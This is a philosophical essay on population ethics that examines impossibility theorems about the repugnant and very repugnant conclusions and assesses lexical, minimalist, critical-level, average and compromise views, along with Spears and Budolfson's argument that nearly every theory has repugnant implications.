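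1. We start with a million people at 100 and raise them to 101, which is better.
2. We raise them again to 102 and add a vast crowd at 0.1, which is no worse.
3. We lower a billion of the newcomers to −100 and raise a far larger number of them to 102. This is no worse, provided that lifting enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones can make up for a slight loss to one person. We can split the billion people's fall into slight losses and make up for each one.
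4. We lower everyone at 102 to 0.3 and raise the rest of the crowd from 0.1 to 0.3. This is no worse, provided that lifting enough worse-off people can make up for a slight loss to someone better off.

We end up with a billion people in torment and an enormous number at 0.3, and this outcome is better than the original million.

Step 2 relies on a version of the Mere Addition Principle under which adding people with positive welfare doesn't make things worse if everyone else becomes better off. Critical-level theorists reject this because, on their view, adding the crowd at 0.1 can be a huge loss.

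Arrhenius's theorem of 2011 does without the principle. It shows that no transitive ranking of populations, complete or not, meets all of these conditions:

- Egalitarian dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size in which everyone is worse off.
- General non-extreme priority: raising enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to one person, however well or badly off that person is.
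- Non-elitism: a slight loss to one well-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Weak non-sadism: for some number of lives at some negative level, adding any group of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- Weak quality addition: whatever population we start from, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones.

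Weak quality addition replaces the earlier theorem's ban on the repugnant conclusion. It is slightly stronger than a ban on the very repugnant conclusion, because it must hold no matter what other people exist. None of the five conditions rules out Parfit's conclusion, so accepting that conclusion no longer removes the inconsistency between them. The total view violates weak quality addition but meets the other four conditions.

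The critical-level view violates weak non-sadism because it implies the strong sadistic conclusion. A view with a range of critical levels from 0 to 10 violates both weak non-sadism and weak quality addition, because each condition requires one addition to be at least as good as another, and on this view the two can be incomparable. Giving up transitivity doesn't help much either, because the versions of Arrhenius's argument about what we ought to choose don't rely on it.

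The proof starts with a population with excellent lives and a background group with barely good lives. The priority condition permits a change in which some of the background group fall into torment while others rise to excellent lives. Weak non-sadism then lets us replace the people in torment with any number of people with barely good lives, and we can level everyone down much as before.

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof, and the corrected result is slightly weaker. Arrhenius claimed to show that adding any amount of suffering, along with enough barely good lives, to one fixed background population can be better than adding any number of excellent lives to it. In Thomas's proof, the background population depends on the amount of suffering, because it must include enough excellent lives to make up for that suffering. Thomas thinks the corrected conclusion is not much less repugnant,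 though it is hard to have clear intuitions about the difference.

### Lexical views

Both proofs cross large differences in welfare by taking many slight steps. Carlson (2015) points out in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* that this works only if a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021), Elliott Thornley calls this assumption finite fine-grainedness. Thomas compares one such step to the benefit of eating a gram of chocolate.

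The assumption conflicts with views that many philosophers hold, although it sounds harmless. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for someone than an eternity of muzak and potatoes, even if every drab day had the same positive value. If he is right, no number of extra drab days can make a drab life as good as the ecstatic one.

Carlson builds a simple theory on this idea. Each life has a higher and a lower welfare score, written in that order, and the lower score matters only when the higher scores are equal. An excellent life might be (1, 0), a barely good one (0, 1) and a terrible one (−1, 0). To compare populations, we add up each score separately. A million excellent lives total (1,000,000, 0). A billion terrible lives and N barely good ones total (−1,000,000,000, N), which is worse however large N is.

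This theory avoids both the repugnant and the very repugnant conclusions, and Carlson shows that it meets all five of Arrhenius's conditions. It meets the priority and non-elitism conditions because they only require that we can make up for slight losses, and a slight loss never changes anyone's higher score. The theory is one of the lexical, or non-Archimedean, views, which rank some goods or bads above any quantity of others.

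Lexical views needn't divide goods into two kinds. Carlson suggests that a very good life may require a combination of things such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Adding mild pleasure to an impoverished life would then always improve it a little, but would never make it very good.

Baker argues against these views with a sequence of lives that contain only pain, from a long, agonising life to one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or slightly less painful. If enough agonising lives are worse than any number of barely bad ones, then, given transitivity and a few other assumptions, the sequence must contain two neighbouring lives such that no number of the milder is worse than one of the harsher. Baker finds this incredible, because ten billion lives that are terrible but not quite hellish would surely be worse than one hellish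 life.

Carlson argues that objections of this kind may beg the question, because lexical theorists deny that small differences in value connect the best and worst things. But Baker's steps are small differences in duration and intensity. Lexical theorists have to say that one of these steps makes a life enormously worse, which is hard to believe.

One could drop the limit for suffering and hold only that enough excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones. Baker then asks whether enough barely good lives can make up for any number of barely bad ones. If they can, some fixed number of excellent lives can too, since these are better than any number of barely good lives. And if any number of hellish lives is less bad than some larger number of barely bad ones, the same excellent lives can also make up for any number of hellish lives. A lexical theorist could avoid this by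 claiming that no number of barely good lives can make up for even one barely bad life. Baker thinks that would be ad hoc, since each barely good life is supposed to make the world better.

The table gives the implications of the three kinds of lexical view that Baker considers, assuming that barely good and barely bad lives can outweigh each other.

| Lives with lexical priority | Repugnant conclusion | Very repugnant conclusion | Main cost |
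|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lives only | No | No | Some number of excellent lives makes up for any number of hellish ones |
| Hellish lives only | Yes | No | No number of excellent lives plus one hellish life is good overall |
| Both | No | No | One excellent life plus any number of barely bad ones is not bad overall |

Someone who wants to accept Parfit's conclusion and reject the very repugnant one has to give priority to hellish lives only. But the future will probably contain many hellish lives, so, as Baker points out, this view implies that immediate, painless extinction would be better in expectation.

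The total view may have its own problems with sequences. In *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, Thornley grants that lexical views must accept either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones or that the ranking of populations is radically incomplete. But Thornley argues that views on which quantity can always make up for quality face an analogous dilemma, so the problem for lexical views gives us little reason to prefer these alternatives.

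Uncertainty seems to me a more serious problem for lexical views. If preventing torment has absolute priority, even a tiny increase in the probability of one tortured life seems to outweigh any benefit to everyone else. Every choice that affects the population could have more than one outcome, and Thornley (2021) reworks Arrhenius's theorems for such choices so that lexical views no longer escape them.

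### Minimalist views

Minimalist views avoid the very repugnant conclusion by giving positive welfare no independent value, so nothing in a barely good life can make up for someone else's torment. On these views, one population is better than another only if it contains less of something bad, such as suffering, craving or, in Fehige's version, frustrated preferences.

These views also avoid the repugnant conclusion if barely good lives contain some suffering or frustration, as Ajantaival assumes. If those lives contained nothing bad, a minimalist would have no objection to a huge population of them, but would not think it better than a small one.

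The same assumption leads to the sadistic conclusion. Suppose one life contains 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, while another contains 5 units of suffering and no happiness. On the usual measure of welfare, these lives score 10 and −5. A minimalist who adds up only suffering scores them −50 and −5, and so thinks it is better to add the second person, whose life has negative welfare on the usual measure.

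A large enough population of excellent lives can rank below a population of tormented ones. A billion people at −100 with no happiness suffer 100 billion units in total. If each excellent life contains one unit of suffering, 101 billion excellent lives contain 101 billion units, and so rank lower. This is harder to accept than the strong sadistic conclusion on the critical-level view, which at least counts lives above the critical level as good.

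A minimalist can avoid this result by giving extreme suffering lexical priority over mild suffering. But adding a wonderful life with one episode of extreme suffering would then be worse than adding any number of lives of mild, unrelieved misery. Without lexical priority, minimalists also have to accept the reverse repugnant conclusion, that for any number of lives of agony, enough lives just below neutral would be worse.

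Minimalists can reply that if welfare is only the absence of suffering or frustration, no life has positive welfare, so the sadistic conclusion can't arise. This changes how we describe the comparison, but minimalists still prefer a billion lives of torment to 101 billion lives that most people would call excellent.

Ajantaival's main defence is that we find it hard to imagine lives in isolation. Minimalists can value a life for what it does for others, and our intuitions about good lives may partly reflect this. Critics object that Fehige's theory ranks one year with every preference satisfied above a century with all but one satisfied. Ajantaival answers that the century could do far more to prevent other people's problems, and that preferring the year is not clearly wrong if the person affects nobody. Effects on others may explain some of our reactions, but it is hard to believe that a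 wonderful century has no value for the person who lives it.

Minimalism also implies that an empty world is at least as good as any other, even one where everyone has a wonderful life with a single headache. Knutsson (2019) discusses the objection that negative utilitarianism would therefore require us to destroy the world if we could, which he calls the world destruction argument. Ajantaival replies that violent attempts to prevent suffering would probably backfire. That is a good reason not to try, but it doesn't change how minimalism ranks the two worlds.

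## The argument that every theory has a repugnant implication

Spears and Budolfson argue that almost every theory implies a version of the repugnant and very repugnant conclusions, once we state those conclusions properly. This includes the average view and other theories that supposedly avoid them. If this is right, a critic of the total view can't use its repugnant implications as a reason to accept the sadistic conclusion, because the rival theories have repugnant implications too.

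### Adding an unaffected population

The usual definitions compare two whole populations that have nobody in common. Real choices are never like this, because people who have already died will have lived the same lives whatever we do. The economist Partha Dasgupta calls choices without such people "Genesis problems" and thinks they are the wrong choices to study.

Spears and Budolfson therefore let both options include the same unaffected population. In their version of the very repugnant conclusion, for any group of excellent lives and any group of terrible ones, there is some unaffected population to which adding the terrible lives and enough barely good ones is better than adding the excellent lives. They call this version unrestricted, whereas Arrhenius's version, in which nobody is unaffected, is restricted.

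The average view avoids the restricted version but not the unrestricted one. Suppose a thousand people live at −10 whatever we do. Adding ten people at 9 brings the mean to about −9.8, and even ten people at 100 would bring it only to about −8.9. If we add ten people at −100 and a million people at 0.000001, the mean is about −0.01, so the average view ranks this addition higher. The mean rises because the million people dilute the misery of the original thousand. The total view ranks adding the ten people at 9 higher, because they add 90 to the total, while the other group subtracts 999.

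In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) describe a similar case in which the many added lives are exactly neutral. Adding them can still be better than adding excellent lives on the average view, but never on the total view.

The unaffected people don't have to be miserable. Suppose a million people live at a welfare level of 0.05. Adding ten people at 100 raises average welfare to about 0.051, while adding ten at −100 and ten million at 0.1 raises it to about 0.095.

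Bill Anglin showed in 1977 that the average view implies Parfit's conclusion when there is an unaffected population, and Arrhenius extended the result to Ng's theory X′. Spears and Budolfson extend it to the very repugnant conclusion, which adds terrible lives, and their proof covers many more theories.

### The theorem

Their theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking that ignores people's identities and meets two conditions:

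- Aggregation: take any group of people and any welfare level. If enough other people live at that level, the whole population is better than an equally large one in which everyone is slightly below the level, and worse than one in which everyone is slightly above it.
- A sign axiom, in either of two forms. One form says that a perfectly equal population with positive welfare is worse than a larger equal population with higher welfare. The other says that any equal population with positive welfare is better than any equal population with negative welfare.

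Aggregation resembles the condition in Bossert and colleagues' theorem that small groups stop mattering in large enough populations. The sign axioms apply only to perfectly equal populations, so the average view satisfies both, even though it violates the Mere Addition Principle.

The proof uses aggregation twice. Suppose we can add either a thousand people at welfare level 100, or a thousand at −100 and some number at 0.1. We start with an unaffected population at 0.05, large enough that the thousand excellent lives hardly matter. By aggregation, adding the excellent lives gives a worse outcome than an equally large population with everyone at 0.06.

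We then make the other addition to the same unaffected population. If we include enough people at 0.1, the unaffected people and the thousand in torment together become the small group. By aggregation, this outcome is better than an equally large population with everyone at 0.09. That population is larger and happier than the one at 0.06, so it is better by the first form of the sign axiom. Adding the thousand in torment and the crowd at 0.1 is therefore better than adding the thousand excellent lives. For a theory that meets only the other form of the axiom, the proof starts with unaffected people slightly below zero.

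The theorem covers the total view, the average view and theory X′, and versions of these that give extra weight to the worse off. Deontologists deny that we must always produce the most welfare, but Cato, Harada and Oshitani use a related property, limit aggregation, to argue that the problem also applies to them unless they are absolutists.

### The extended version

Some theories escape the argument because they violate one of its axioms. The critical-level view satisfies aggregation but violates both forms of the sign axiom. With a critical level of 10, for example, a population of a billion people at welfare level 9 is worse than a population of a million at level 8. Rank-discounted utilitarianism and maximin violate aggregation, because the worst-off people keep their influence however many others there are.

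Spears and Budolfson reply that a theory can escape the theorem and still have repugnant implications. On the critical-level view, a million people at 0.1 are better than a hundred million at 8. This seems worse than Parfit's conclusion because the preferred population is smaller as well as less happy. Their example for rank-discounted utilitarianism is much weaker because it relies on two welfare levels that are very close together. Few people would object to ranking two people at 0.1 above one person at 0.11.

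To cover these theories, Spears and Budolfson extend the very repugnant conclusion to include tiny gains for people who exist either way. Each person receives at most one tiny benefit, either a slight rise in welfare or a life barely worth living. The extended conclusion is that, given some base population, creating the terrible lives and providing enough of these benefits is better than creating the excellent lives.

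They prove that this follows from any complete, transitive and continuous ranking that does not depend on people's identities, counts a gain to one person as an improvement if nobody loses, and satisfies half of the aggregation axiom. That half requires a population with enough people at some level to be worse than an equally large one with everyone slightly above that level.

Suppose a vast number of people live at a welfare level of −100.1. If this original population is large enough, adding a million people at 100 is worse than having everyone at −100. But we can get everyone to −100 by adding a million people at −100 and raising all the others by 0.1. So creating a million people in torment, along with the tiny gains for the others, is better than creating a million people with excellent lives.

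Under maximin, one small gain to the worst-off person can justify creating people with negative welfare instead of people with positive welfare. If that person is at −200, raising them to −199.9 and creating a million people at −100 is better than leaving them at −200 and creating a million people at 100.

The case with the vast base population is less troubling than the original very repugnant conclusion because the tiny gains go to people in torment. Many critics of Parfit's conclusion might agree that slight relief for enough tormented people matters more than which million people we create. Both outcomes also contain the same number of people, so the example does not trade the quality of lives against their number. It belongs with older puzzles about whether many small benefits can outweigh a few large ones, which arise even when the population is fixed.

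The total view, unlike maximin, also implies a version of the extended conclusion in which the gains go to people who already have excellent lives. If enough people rise from a welfare level of 100 to 100.1, that can make up for creating a million people in torment instead of a million happy people. Both theories imply the extended conclusion, but in very different cases, and most people would find some of these cases much worse than others.

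The proof does not apply to lexical views, which are not continuous, or to critical ranges, which do not rank every pair of populations. Critical ranges still imply the extended conclusion, because the ranking of two populations of the same size is the same at every critical level.

It is harder to show that lexical views have a repugnant implication. Budolfson and Spears suppose that opera belongs to the higher kind of welfare, so that one more minute of it for one person outweighs lives of severe intestinal pain for everyone else. A lexical theorist could answer that severe pain belongs to the higher kind too, as terrible lives do in Carlson's theory. Even so, the minute of opera would outweigh any number of milder pains.

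### Can repugnance still count against a theory?

Spears and Budolfson infer that repugnance cannot help us choose between theories. They argue that if implying the restricted conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory, then implying the unrestricted one should be too, because the existence of people we cannot affect does not make a choice less repugnant. But the unrestricted conclusion would disqualify nearly every theory in use. They conclude that neither version disqualifies a theory, and they apply the same reasoning to theories that imply only the extended version.

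A critic of the total view can reply that it implies enough barely good lives are a better addition than any given group of excellent lives, whoever else exists, whereas the average view implies this only for some unaffected populations. For any fixed unaffected population, the average view ranks adding some group of excellent lives above adding any number of barely good ones, which the total view never does. With the thousand people at −10, for example, adding 200 people at 100 raises the mean to about 8, while adding people at 0.1 could never raise it above 0.1.

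This matters if Parfit's conclusion seems repugnant because it lets slight goods add up to outweigh anything. In the examples above, the average view prefers the barely good lives because they raise a very low average. That is a strange reason to create them, but it doesn't depend on adding up slight goods.

The difference is less reassuring when we consider real unaffected people. About 120 billion people have lived before us. If their average welfare were −10, the average view would rank adding 12 billion people at 0.1 above adding a billion at 100, while the total view would do so only if there were more than a trillion people at 0.1. Past lives may well have been better than that, but it is hard to believe that the value of future lives depends on how well the dead lived.

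So the unrestricted cases weaken the average view as a way to avoid repugnance, but they do not remove the objection to the total view. Spears and Budolfson show that a single repugnant case cannot be enough to reject a theory, at least among the theories their results cover. Theories can still differ in how many such cases they have and how bad those cases are. A commenter in the forum thread *Spears & Budolfson, 'Repugnant conclusions'* (Pablo 2021) similarly argued that some people find the very repugnant conclusion worse than anything negative utilitarianism implies.

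Ajantaival develops this reply for minimalist views, on which nothing has positive value except as a way of reducing what is bad. Responding to an earlier version of Spears and Budolfson's argument, Ajantaival grants that some of these views imply an extended conclusion, on which we may create many terrible lives to reduce very slightly the suffering of each person in a vast population. But they never allow us to create terrible lives to produce extra happiness that relieves nobody's suffering. Theories that let happiness outweigh suffering, such as the total view, have both implications.

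Minimalists who give extreme suffering lexical priority can also avoid creating it for trivial gains. The comparison is convincing for the cases it includes, but Ajantaival deliberately leaves out the loss of the excellent lives, which many people would count as another drawback of minimalism.

### The additive impossibility result

A more recent theorem, the additive impossibility result, reaches a similar conclusion without the aggregation axiom. It is closer to Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, which relied on weak non-sadism, the condition that adding some group of terrible lives is never better than adding good ones. Someone who thinks that adding barely good lives can make a happy population much worse has reason to doubt that condition. The new theorem requires only that some population of terrible lives is worse, by itself, than any population of only good lives.

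The other main conditions are the familiar ones about slight losses, the assumption that a finite number of slight steps connects any two welfare levels, and a ban on cycles, in which each of several populations is better than the one before and the first is better than the last. Together these conditions imply a version of the very repugnant conclusion with an unaffected population. The proof shows that a theory without this implication would run in a circle:

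1. We start with an enormous population at 0.1, lower some of its members to −101 and raise the rest to 0.2. This is better if enough people gain.
2. We treat most of the people at −101 as unaffected, and replace everyone else with a group of excellent lives. This is better if the theory avoids the very repugnant conclusion even with an unaffected population.
3. We lower the excellent lives to −100 and raise the people at −101 to −100. This is better if the people who gain greatly outnumber those who lose.
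4. We replace this population, now entirely in torment, with the original one at 0.1. This is better because every life in the original population is good.

The critical-level view avoids the circle by denying the last step, but doing so commits it to the strong sadistic conclusion. Lexical views can deny that slight steps connect the welfare levels, and under maximin no amount of gain can make up for a loss to the worst-off person. A theory that accepts the usual trade-offs and rejects the strong sadistic conclusion cannot avoid the circle in any of these ways.

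The same trade-offs also make it hard to accept Parfit's conclusion without accepting the very repugnant conclusion. If a huge population at 0.1 is better than some happy population, we can lower a billion people in the huge population to −100 and raise enough of the others to 0.2. The trade-offs imply that the result is better still, and so better than the happy population, which is the very repugnant conclusion. Anyone who thinks the very repugnant conclusion is much worse than Parfit's therefore has to object to a trade-off between people in a population of fixed size.

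### Calibrating the compromise theories

Critics of theory X′ and rank-discounted utilitarianism argue that these theories must cap the value of extra lives so high that they still have the same implications as the total view in many of the cases that seemed repugnant.

Suppose that a trillion people will ever live, with an average welfare of 100, and that a life that is happy by today's standards has a welfare of only 50. Many people would think that adding one such life does not make things worse. The addition lowers the average by half a trillionth of its value, so for theory X′ to match this judgment, the multiplier for population size must grow by at least that proportion. The multiplier's ceiling must then be at least about 800 billion, which means that k must be extremely close to 1.

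With that ceiling, theory X′ ranks slightly more than a billion people at 0.1 above a million at 100. It requires only about 600,000 more people than the total view does.

The result is stronger if the future is larger and happier. In one version of the calculation, the ceiling is about 2.3 trillion. Theory X′ then ranks 1.3 trillion lives above ten billion lives that are each a hundred times better, while the total view would require just over a trillion lives. A similar calculation for rank-discounted utilitarianism gives about 1.13 trillion.

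Defenders could limit how much any one person's welfare counts, so that wonderful future lives count for little more than happy present ones. The cap could then be lower, but large gains to people who are already happy would hardly matter. Defenders could also deny that adding the life at 50 is harmless, though this implies that an ordinary happy life can make the world worse.

The calibrated theories still differ from the total view. With a ceiling of 800 billion, theory X′ ranks a billion people at 100 above any number of people at 0.1, since the first group is worth nearly 100 billion and the second can never be worth more than 80 billion. But it is hard to see why it should be impossible to outweigh a billion excellent lives if it is possible to outweigh a million.

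### The statement by 29 authors

In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers and economists, agree that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate. They also agree that the fact that plausible principles support the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive.

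The statement endorses neither the repugnant conclusion nor the total view, and it takes no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. It is therefore weaker than Spears and Budolfson's claim that the conclusion gives no guidance. Someone could sign it and still think the repugnant conclusion counts heavily against a theory. Asheim and Zuber signed it, although they had defended rank-discounted utilitarianism partly because it avoids the conclusion.

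The signatories also disagree about the reasons. Some rely on the familiar defences of the conclusion, while others think that we should judge theories mainly by realistic cases, or that the idea of a life barely worth living may not be clear enough to support the objection. Zuber and colleagues summarise these arguments and say that each signatory accepts at least one, and that some reject others.

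Critics complained that the statement offers little argument and pressures readers to defer to a long list of experts. Its defenders replied that the arguments had been in print for years, yet much of the field still treated the repugnant conclusion as something a theory must avoid. This is a fair defence of publishing the statement, but the statement offers no new argument to readers who were unpersuaded by the earlier ones.
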